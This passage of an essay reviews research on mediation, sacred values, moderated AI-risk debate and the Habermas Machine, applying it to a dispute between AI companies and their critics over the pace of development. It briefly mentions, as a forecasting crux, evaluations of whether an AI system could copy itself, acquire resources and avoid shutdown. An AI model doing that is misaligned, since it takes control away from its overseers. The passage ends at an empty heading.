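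Researchers disagree about which of these errors is more common. Menninga describes mediation as a tool for the most difficult cases. Beardsley's statistics on international crises suggest that mediation happens when the bargaining is manageable, or when someone wants talks for a reason other than peace. Both could be right about different conflicts, since Svensson reports that the sides in civil wars accept mediation only when the conflict is very damaging, but finds no such pattern in conflicts between states.

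Selection can also distort the comparison between biased and neutral mediators. Gartner and Premack (2014) argue that regional organisations are inherently biased in their neighbours' civil wars, and that governments and rebels turn to them only when costs are high, victory is unlikely and few alternatives remain. If so, a poor record for these organisations might reflect the difficulty of those wars more than the organisations' bias. Beardsley tried to correct for selection by modelling which crises got a mediator along with how they ended. The type of mediator seemed to matter only after this correction. That is a reason to distrust comparisons that don't correct for selection, but Beardsley's result depends heavily on the correction being right.

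### What mediators put into a deal

The type of mediator also seems to affect what the sides agree to. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) examined 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Agreements that involved a biased mediator were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions for justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, which gives them a reason to hurry the sides into signing, while biased mediators insist on terms that will protect their own side after the fighting stops.

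The side a mediator favours influences the terms of the agreement. Mediators who favoured rebels tended to produce political power sharing and outside guarantees, while those who favoured governments tended to produce regional power sharing and amnesties for the government's side. Svensson points out that an amnesty makes peace more acceptable to the people who have to agree to it, but lets human-rights abusers go free.

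If brokers in the AI dispute behave the same way, a neutral one who wants an accord by a certain date might accept a promise to take "adequate time" over safety. A broker close to the critics would hold out for inspections and penalties. One close to the companies might ask for protection from lawsuits over past accidents. Either partisan broker would probably produce a more detailed agreement than the neutral one, and the details would favour the side that broker was protecting.

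Svensson's figures cover only talks that ended in an agreement, so they leave out any in which a biased mediator held out for better terms and got nothing. They also count provisions that other researchers associate with lasting peace, without showing that peace lasted in these 124 cases. Svensson chose this measure because, as *International Mediation Bias and Peacemaking* argues, the usual measures of success ignore how a deal handles the issue that the sides were fighting about. That is a good objection to judging mediation by whether the sides signed, but a well-designed agreement can still collapse.

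### Whether the peace lasts

Beardsley has done the most to find out whether mediated agreements last. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008) uses international crises from 1918 to 2001 to test the idea that mediation helps at first but does harm later. Mediation makes it easier for the sides to find a deal they can both accept, but that deal may be less durable than one they would have reached by themselves.

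*The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) reports that nearly half of the crises since 1918 ended in some kind of agreement. Of those, 52% recurred, compared with 50% of the crises that ended without one, so reaching an agreement predicted almost nothing about whether the peace would last. In a separate comparison covering ten years, 34% of mediated conflicts relapsed, compared with 21% of unmediated ones. Mediation helped for the first few years, but the benefit had disappeared after about four and a half years.

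Beardsley's explanation is that outside pressure fades. A powerful mediator can offer the sides aid if they sign and threaten them if they refuse, so they may sign a deal that neither would have accepted otherwise. When the mediator loses interest or influence, the sides have less reason to comply. Talks can also interrupt a war before the sides have learned how strong and determined their opponents are, which makes them more likely to disagree about that later.

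*Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley 2013) illustrates this with Rwanda. In 1993 outside governments heavily pressured the two sides in its civil war to sign the Arusha Accords, and promised a peacekeeping force to guarantee them. The force was slow to arrive and weaker than expected. Hutu extremists whom the negotiators had deliberately left out of the peace process used the opportunity to establish their dominance. Genocide followed in 1994, and it was far more dangerous to civilians than the civil war the accords were meant to end.

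Pressure can still be worth its risks when people are dying. Mediators with little leverage failed to stop the war in Bosnia. Then, in 1995, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke, backed by NATO bombing, pushed through the Dayton Accords. Beardsley credits that effort with stopping the killing, though he thought in 2013 that Bosnia was still at real risk of renewed conflict.

Camp David is an example of a deal backed by continued pressure from the mediator. *The Mediation Dilemma*, The National's review of Beardsley's book, describes how the United States could credibly promise to keep enforcing the deal because it gave generous aid to both Egypt and Israel and had its own interest in stability there. Few mediators have as much money or as strong a reason to stay involved.

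Lighter forms of mediation may produce a more durable peace. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, found that mediators who used rewards and threats had the strongest effect on whether the sides reached a formal agreement. Mediators who only helped the sides communicate had the strongest effect on whether tension stayed lower afterwards. Wilkenfeld, who co-wrote that study, later reviewed a wider body of research in *Challenges to Crisis Management in the Current International System* (2018) and concluded that heavy use of leverage brings more agreements but has little or no effect on long-term success.

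Other evidence is more favourable to mediation. *Mediating International Crises*, which draws on the same database, reports that tension tended to fall over the long term after mediated crises. *Patterns of Peacemaking* (Svensson and Lundgren, 2015), a research summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, concluded that mediation makes a short-term settlement more likely but found no evidence of a positive long-term effect. Finding no long-term benefit is different from finding long-term harm, and a truce that lasts three years saves lives during those years even if the war then resumes.

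Selection might also explain the fragile agreements. If mediators get the hardest conflicts, more of their agreements will fail, whatever they do. But agreements in hard conflicts should be fragile from the start. Beardsley instead finds that the benefit of mediation wears off after a few years, which is closer to what we would expect if pressure from the mediators faded. The evidence isn't decisive, because mediators probably use the most pressure in the conflicts that are hardest to settle.

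### What carries over to AI disputes

Any agreement that depends on an outsider's threats, including one about AI, can weaken when those threats fade. Suppose a government gets several labs to accept a slower pace by threatening them with a strict law. If an election removes the threat, the labs lose much of their reason to comply. After a war, peacekeepers can sometimes maintain the pressure. An evaluator with permanent access to the labs could maintain some of it by reporting violations.

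Svensson's result about government-biased mediators is harder to apply, because neither side in the AI dispute closely resembles a government facing rebels. The companies resemble the government in that they have the power and would have to give some of it up. They may fear that critics would use each concession to demand another, and a broker who favoured the companies could reassure them. But a company that promised to slow down could cheat by training a model in secret. The critics would need reassurance about that, and they would be more likely to believe a broker from their own side.

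Warring sides often negotiate when both are suffering and neither can win. The AI dispute also lacks this kind of stalemate, because an impasse hurts mainly the pro-caution side. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped to end the war between Indonesia and rebels in Aceh without any power to reward or punish them. But the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already created momentum for peace. Beardsley concludes that mediators without leverage do well when the sides are ready to settle but struggle to make them ready. A neutral mediator in the AI dispute might therefore achieve little until an accident or the prospect of a strict law makes the companies want a deal.

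A neutral mediator could try to change this by approaching the people the two sides depend on. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States, Israel's main supporter, and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Svensson credits this mediation with turning the United States from a supporter of one side into a peacemaker. A broker might similarly begin with the investors and governments that support the labs, since they could press the labs in ways the broker could not.

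AI disputes also involve many parties, which makes a deal harder to find. Wilkenfeld suggests that mediators may need to start with those who can block an agreement and bring in others later, but warns that people left out may try to wreck the agreement. For AI, the first group would probably include the leading labs and the governments that could regulate them. Campaigners left out of the talks could fight the result in legislatures and courts, and a foreign lab left out could carry on as before.

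Like the bargaining models, the record is less informative about conflicts over values, since power sharing offers nothing to people who think no company should be allowed to risk human extinction. The research methods may also be better suited to studying bargaining than questions of principle. *Knowledge production on mediation* (Hellmüller, 2023) reviewed 64 articles from the two leading journals on the subject and found that most relied on quantitative methods and rational choice theories.

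Wars also change during peace talks, but AI may change faster. Danneman (2013) points out in *Committing to Bargain* that armies can use a ceasefire to build up their strength, and may ask for talks with no intention of bargaining. A lab could likewise train its next model while negotiating over the current one. Even if everyone negotiated honestly, a limit written for this year's models might make little sense for next year's.

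An AI agreement would therefore need regular revision, which is not necessarily a sign of failure. Family courts provide some evidence, and unlike the studies of wars, it comes from an experiment that assigned mediation at random. *Divorce Mediation* (Emery, Sbarra and Grover, 2005) followed 71 custody disputes for twelve years. Parents who had mediated changed their agreements 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.3 times for the other parents. The extra changes might mean that the original agreements were poor, or that the parents could still adapt them as their children grew up. The number of amendments to an AI accord would be similarly ambiguous. It would be more informative to know whether the labs and their critics had agreed on the amendments or one side had forced them on the other.

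## Experiments on value disputes and on people who disagree about AI

Experimenters can randomly assign people to different offers or kinds of help, whereas nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Random assignment makes it much easier to tell what caused a change, and experiments also let researchers study value conflicts separately from conflicts of interest. But participants usually have little power and no duty to carry out what they agree to.

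### Why people refuse to trade some values

Ordinary bargaining often works by trading one issue for another, which negotiators call logrolling. Suppose an AI company and its critics are negotiating over the length of a pause and over access for outside evaluators. Getting its way on the pause is worth 80 points to the company, and getting its way on access is worth 20. For the critics, access is worth 70 and the pause 30. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 50 points. If the company wins on the pause and the critics win on access, the company gets 80 and the critics get 70.

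Logrolling fails when one side regards an issue as sacred. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to weigh it against money or other ordinary goods. Sacred values can be secular, such as racial equality for many liberals and individual autonomy for some libertarians. The paper calls an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off.

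People refuse these trades because being willing to compare already betrays the value. As Tetlock and colleagues put it, "to compare is to destroy." A parent who seriously considers a price for a child has failed as a parent, even if the parent turns the offer down. The difficulty of the comparison doesn't explain the refusal, since shoppers compare apples with oranges all the time.

Their experiments found that people responded to such trades with outrage and with "moral cleansing", or acts that reaffirm the threatened value. Their theory also predicts that observers will be angrier the longer a decision-maker considers a taboo trade, even if the decision-maker rejects it. That would be a serious problem for mediators, who need both sides to consider offers carefully. The leader of a campaign against AI might lose supporters by spending a month on a company's proposal and then rejecting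 it.

People may be less rigid than they sound. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that they often acquiesce when someone presents a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values. Many people would be offended by a proposal to accept some risk of human extinction for company profits, but they might at least discuss accepting it to save patients who would otherwise die waiting for a cure. Both descriptions could be true of the same decision, so a broker who chooses between them has considerable influence over the answer. Acquiescing is also weaker than agreeing, and people who gave way because of one description may change their minds when they hear another.

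### Money and apologies in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Laboratory studies of sacred values mostly used American students and imaginary situations. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, instead surveyed people living with a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

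Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

In each survey, a random third of the participants saw a compromise alone, another third saw it with an added material benefit, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table shows one per group.

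| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
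| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit made people who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as bargaining theory would predict. But it made absolutists angrier about the deal and more supportive of violence to stop it. This also happened in the experiments where the benefit was a life free from war and terrorism rather than money.

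The symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile, though they brought no practical gain. The settlers' deal, for instance, already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so giving up the right of return changed nothing in practice. The concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would be intensely angry or disgusted, and cut by three-quarters the odds that a settler would strongly support violence. If 40% of each group would otherwise have reacted that way, the figures would fall to about 26% of the students and 14% of the settlers. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so they seem to have cared about the concession for its own sake.

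Some leaders spoke similarly. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should apologize for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and that talks about the right of return could follow. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas had recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man wanted the other side to go first, so a mediator could help by arranging for both gestures to happen at once.

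That would still be hard to do, because the symbolic concession one side wants may be taboo for the other. Giving up the right of return made settlers less hostile, but most of the refugees refused to consider it. The experiments measured how each side reacted to a package, not whether two sides could negotiate one. The deals were also hypothetical, and people may not act the way they answer a survey. Because the study assigned the offers at random, it does provide good evidence that the same payment can make one opponent more willing to settle and another less.

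In the AI dispute, the absolutists might be people who think that no company may impose a risk of extinction on the public. They could see an offer to share AI profits with everyone as a bribe. They might respond better if the companies acknowledged the public's right to refuse the risk, and if the critics acknowledged in turn that delay could lead to deaths. Nobody in the study was asked about AI, but a dispute over a technology can also become sacred. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first.

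### What helps negotiators in a value conflict

A broker often has little control over what the sides offer but can influence how they approach the talks. Harinck and Druckman (2017) tested three ways of doing this in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, with 127 pairs of negotiators in conflict over either resources or values. For each kind of conflict, some pairs got no intervention, while others got one that encouraged them to think well of the other negotiator, one that stressed an identity they shared, or one based on transaction costs, meaning the burdens of the bargaining itself.

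Pairs with a value conflict generally reached worse joint outcomes than pairs with a resource conflict. Differences in tactics, such as how much negotiators logrolled or tried to force the other to give way, helped explain the gap. When negotiators were encouraged to think well of each other, the pairs with a value conflict did better than those with a resource conflict. Stressing a shared identity did not improve the outcomes of value conflicts.

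This is a warning for brokers in the AI dispute, who might begin by reminding everyone that they all want AI to benefit humanity. Koçak and colleagues point out that divisions over AI persist despite that shared interest. The experiment suggests that brokers would do better to get each side to notice what is admirable about the other, such as the critics' concern for future generations or the companies' hopes of curing disease. This approach is less useful in a dispute over market share, where negotiators already did fairly well without help.

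In a later experiment, reported in *Values and interests*, Harinck and Druckman added a mediator who was either directive, steering the negotiators toward a settlement, or facilitative, mainly helping them to talk. They combined each style with an explicit or an implicit way of getting negotiators to think well of each other. Negotiators reached the best joint outcomes with a directive mediator and the implicit method. The experiment measured the settlements they reached but not whether those settlements lasted, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Beardsley's evidence from international crises, where the lightest form of mediation did most to keep tension down afterwards.

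Even a good settlement may leave people unhappy. *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) compared people who negotiated over values with people who negotiated over practical benefits. When both groups got the same objective outcome, those who negotiated over values felt worse about the negotiation and had less respect for the other person as an equal. Getting negotiators into an integrative mindset, in which they look for solutions that serve both sides, counteracted both effects. A broker who judged an AI accord only by its terms might therefore miss early signs that one side would reopen it.

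A weakness of all three experiments is that they compare joint outcomes by scoring each settlement, and someone who holds a value sacred would say that no score can capture what they gave up. The method probably works best for values that people hold strongly but are still willing to negotiate.

### Two months of moderated debate about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a moderated discussion on the AI dispute itself. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts thought AI was much more likely to cause human extinction than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world events over the next year or two. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers objected that the groups hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments, so the institute ran a longer and more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg,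 Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The project had 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The researchers expected the other eleven, the concerned group, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Many in the concerned group were AI safety researchers. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. This probably produced good advocates for the concerned side, but it also meant that the funder helped choose them.

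Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics read the main arguments for AI risk and questioned outside experts. Everyone debated on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would probably be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

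At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Two months later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussions caused only part of this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

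Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. By the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, although three of the eleven concerned participants were not. This counts against some brokers' hope that each side will be persuaded once it understands the other.

### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

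The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without this danger appearing. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

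This is partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also expect a better than 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. This person's estimate would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% in the likelier case that it didn't. By the project's standards, the event would be a fairly strong crux.

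The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether AI safety researchers would change their minds, but the typical skeptic would learn nothing from that. Participants also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. Ten thought explosive economic growth by 2070 would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate less, and four saw no effect. A broker who proved that the economy was growing explosively could therefore leave the two sides further apart.

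This stemmed from a disagreement about how to reason. Skeptics tended to think many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. With five such steps, each with an even chance, the risk of catastrophe is about 3% if all five must go wrong to cause it and about 97% if all five must go right to prevent it. The longer debates in this project suggest that some of the differences Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests come from deeper habits that a neutral inquiry into AI would be unlikely to change, such as how far to trust an argument with many steps.

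The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group a 40% chance. One skeptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. People who think like that could agree on a policy even if they disagreed about the probability. Participants didn't negotiate a policy during the project, so it provides much more evidence about persuasion than about negotiated agreement.

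It also had no comparison group that debated without moderators, so it can't show what the moderators contributed. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how the wider public would respond. The estimates are also old, and some of the participants might well give different numbers today. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

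Later work has tried to improve the method. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to map how one event would change the odds of the next, to find more informative questions about AI risk. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing scientists work together on a dispute in psychology. The two sides in the AI dispute can test parts of their disagreement, but they can't run a decisive test, as scientists in that kind of dispute can, because it would require the catastrophe to happen.

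### An AI model as mediator

The moderators in the AI risk project mostly asked questions and left the writing to the participants. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground itself. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions.

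In a typical session, five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the statements that did best. The participants ranked these, criticized the winner in private, and received revised statements based on their criticisms. The process took about 15 minutes per question. It resembles how a human mediator meets each side separately and then makes a proposal.

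To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

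The machine's advantage over the human mediators was real but modest, and those mediators were amateurs. They could not revise their statements after hearing criticism, which is a large part of what a professional mediator does. They also wrote less, averaging about 105 words to the machine's 126, though participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

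### How far opinions moved

Groups were less divided after using the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of the group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

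When participants only read each other's opinions, with no mediator, their agreement didn't change, so mediation of some kind seems to have mattered. The machine may not have been essential, since an exploratory analysis found similar movement in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. In 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had stayed the same.

Opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, which could mean that the machine was just putting pressure on the minority. The researchers found some evidence against this. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after participants criticized the statements. Groups that saw more statements leaning toward the majority also did not move further in that direction.

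The researchers then repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to match the British population by age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for public deliberation, describes the study's whole sample of 5,734 as representative, but only these 200 were. The group discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted an easier route for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years, didn't change.

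The AI dispute probably falls between these cases. Many members of the public haven't settled their views on it and might shift, as they did on prisons. Amodei, Huang and Tegmark have argued their positions publicly, so the Brexit result may be a better guide to how they would respond.

### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted consensus to be the goal of deliberation, and that a system built to maximize consensus may get in the way of people reasoning for themselves. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the statistics are sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. The machine's makers concede that private exchanges with it may give people less chance to build relationships.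 On consensus, they reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

Another criticism, which the same paper attributes to Palomo Hernández, is that the system's design already contains choices about values. One such choice is how to combine the group's preferences. Suppose five people score two statements about AI policy out of ten. Four give the first statement 9 and one gives it 1. For the second, four give 6 and one gives 5. The first statement has the higher average, 7.4 against 5.8, and would also win a vote. The second is better for whoever likes the result least. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version that could follow either principle. They see the choice of rule as a transparent way to control how much weight minorities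 get. But someone still has to choose the rule, and the two sides of a value conflict may want different ones.

The machine also can't check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and the researchers screened its questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. The underlying model, Chinchilla, is far weaker than current models, so a new version would probably write better statements. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works.

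The machine has a more obvious problem in the AI dispute, because its maker, Google DeepMind, is one of the companies whose pace of development is in question. The researchers found no sign that bias in the model had shifted people's opinions in the British experiment, but an audit on asylum and prisons can't show how the model would handle a question about limits on its maker. Using a rival company's model would create the same conflict of interest. Critics could reasonably ask for a model that neither side controls and a record of its drafts that both sides could inspect.

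Companies would also have more reason than the volunteers to mislead the machine. A volunteer gained little by lying about the voting age, but a lab, like the countries in Fey and Ramsay's model, could get better terms by hiding what it would accept. Using rankings rather than scores stops participants from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a proposal, but they can still lie about the order of their preferences.

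The participants also didn't have to do anything after endorsing a statement, such as close a prison, give something up or check whether others had kept their promises. People can endorse vague wording because it commits them to so little. Both the labs and their critics might endorse Amodei's phrase "adequate time", for instance, and the machine would count that as common ground.

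## How neutral procedures can favour one side

The statistics on wars and most of the negotiation experiments record how talks ended, but little about what the mediator did during them. A few researchers have instead taped ordinary mediation sessions and studied what people said. The disputes were domestic or local, and much smaller than the one over AI. The recordings show how a broker can steer people toward an outcome without openly taking a side.

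### A divorce mediator and two houses

*Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) draws on recordings of 45 sessions at a British divorce mediation service, covering 15 cases and three mediators, and analyses about thirteen minutes of one session in detail. Greatbatch and Dingwall used recordings because participants' own accounts are unreliable. Clients want to seem competent, and mediators want to attract more work.

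The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two children under five. Hazel and the children lived in the family home, and Paul was staying with his sister. They also owned a second house, worth about £20,000 less, which they let to tenants. Paul wanted to sell both houses immediately so that he could buy somewhere to live. Hazel wanted to stay where she was.

The mediator never explored Paul's plan. She asked whether he could live in the second house, whether he could get the tenants out, and whether one house each would be an equal division. When he objected that the family home was worth more, she mentioned that Hazel's father had paid off its mortgage, which might entitle Hazel to a larger share. Hazel said she didn't expect one. Paul worried that he couldn't afford the maintenance payments while Hazel kept the house, and that this would affect the children. The mediator replied, "you're not proposing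 to take their home away", which would be hard for a father to contradict. She then asked Hazel, but not Paul, whether she would try the maintenance plan, and moved to close the session.

Greatbatch and Dingwall describe a mediator who repeatedly gave one option a chance to be discussed and gave the other none, which they call selective facilitation. She could have defended each remark as a question, a suggestion or a summary, and her preference shows only in the pattern of her remarks. A mediator can keep people to the topic without favouring anyone.

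The couple reached no decision about the houses, which gave Hazel what she wanted for the time being because she was already living in the family home. A broker in the AI dispute might likewise suggest settling the easy points first and coming back to the release date later. This would favour the company if it were free to release its model in the meantime.

The mediator may have been right, since Hazel would usually count as the weaker party and the children had a good reason to stay in their home. Greatbatch and Dingwall say the mediator's conduct was not unethical, and they don't claim that exploring a sale would have changed the outcome. They report that steering was common in their recordings, but all three mediators worked for one service, where the staff were experienced social workers. The study is good evidence that a mediator can steer people while appearing neutral, but it can't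 show how often mediators do so elsewhere or how much difference it makes to settlements.

A lack of complaints doesn't show that a mediation hearing was fair. In *Disputing Neutrality*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker note that people who think a mediator is biased very rarely say so during the hearing. The researchers could study such a complaint only because someone happened to make one on camera.

### The advantage of speaking first

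For *Practice and Paradox* (1991), Cobb and Rifkin taped more than 30 sessions at community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second person to speak only denied the first person's story. Cobb and Rifkin infer that one person often never comes across as having a legitimate case. Guinee writes in *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings* (2018) that Cobb and Rifkin found that the first story tends to "colonize" later ones and that the outcome is usually tied to it.

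A mediator who lets one side speak first influences what the talks are about, even if both sides' accounts are true. If an AI company begins by describing hospitals that are waiting for its new model, its critics have to explain why they would keep the model from patients. If the critics begin by describing a safety test that the model failed, the company has to explain why it wants to release the model anyway.

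This evidence is weaker than that from the divorce recording. The article relies mainly on the interviews, and nobody assigned the speaking order at random. If people with a grievance usually speak first and usually have the better case, the outcome could match the first story even if speaking order had no effect. Still, the remedy takes little effort. Cobb suggests that mediators meet each person privately beforehand to help them develop a complete account. A broker in the AI dispute could also collect both sides' accounts in writing before anyone speaks.

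### Who chooses the broker and who is absent

Greatbatch and Dingwall worry less about a mediator steering a couple who chose the mediator freely than one whose mediator was supplied by a court programme. Free choice offers less protection if one side is a regular customer. An AI company might need a mediator ten times in a decade, and a small campaign group only once. Even if they split the fee equally, most of the mediator's future income would depend on the company.

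The choice of participants can matter more than the choice of broker. *Mediation Theory and Practice* (1981) describes and rejects Lawrence Susskind's argument that environmental mediators should not be neutral. Susskind thought they should concern themselves with how a deal affects groups that are poorly represented or can't be represented, and with its long-term effects on others.

The largest absent group in the AI dispute is the public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In February, before the summer's incidents, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly.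 Majorities across party lines share this concern. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

A broker who gave the pro-speed and pro-caution sides one seat each would treat the sides evenly, but would give the 35% who answered "about right" or "too slow" in the September poll as much representation as the 64% who answered "too fast". If the broker invited only the heads of AI companies, the majority might have only executives who plan to keep building to speak for it.

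These polls don't show how long a delay people want or what they would give up for it. They also cover only Americans, and a majority can be wrong about a risk. Nor do they settle who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, but 28% wanted the industry in charge of oversight, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A broker could still use polls to notice when all the participants hold a view that few other people share.

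Adding more people from the same two camps may not help. Bristow and colleagues advise people to act as "surprising validators" by saying openly when they agree with the other side. An AI company's engineer could support a delay, for example, or a safety campaigner could accept that a particular model is safe to release. A broker could include people willing to do this.

### Questions that never come up

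Even the right participants can discuss only what is on the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argue in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that people who study power focus too much on decisions and overlook how a community limits itself to deciding "safe" issues. One of their examples is Springdale, a small American town whose school administrators had serious grievances. Rural values dominated the town, custom required unanimous decisions and most of the leaders were not professionals, so the administrators kept quiet and their grievances never came to a vote.

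Talks on "how companies should test a model before release" could favour the companies, even though the topic sounds neutral, because it assumes that they will build the model. Campaigners who object to building it might say nothing for fear of not being invited again. Requiring unanimous decisions would make this worse, since any one company could then keep a question off the agenda.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objects that the "nondecision" is not a useful analytical concept, partly because it confuses deliberate, hidden control with a general bias in how a community works. Bachrach and Baratz concede that nobody can see a nondecision, but say that researchers can observe the grievance and whatever is holding it back. That is fairly easy in the AI dispute because both sides publish their demands, so anyone can list them before the talks and check which ones never reach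 the agenda. Debnam's distinction still matters when explaining why a demand is missing, because the broker may have blocked it or its supporters may have decided that raising it was hopeless.

An issue can also fade from discussion after someone raises it. *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1999) examines how this happens to allegations of violence between the couple.

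Rules about evidence can have as much effect as the agenda. Suppose an honest panel of experts puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 30%. The company can release it if the sides have agreed to delay only when danger is more likely than not, but has to wait if they have agreed to allow a release only when the chance of danger is below 5%. The rules also determine what kind of evidence counts. A panel that accepts only harms that AI has already caused will leave out any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, while one that accepts forecasts will have to choose between forecasters who may still disagree widely after months of debate.

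### Pressure to agree

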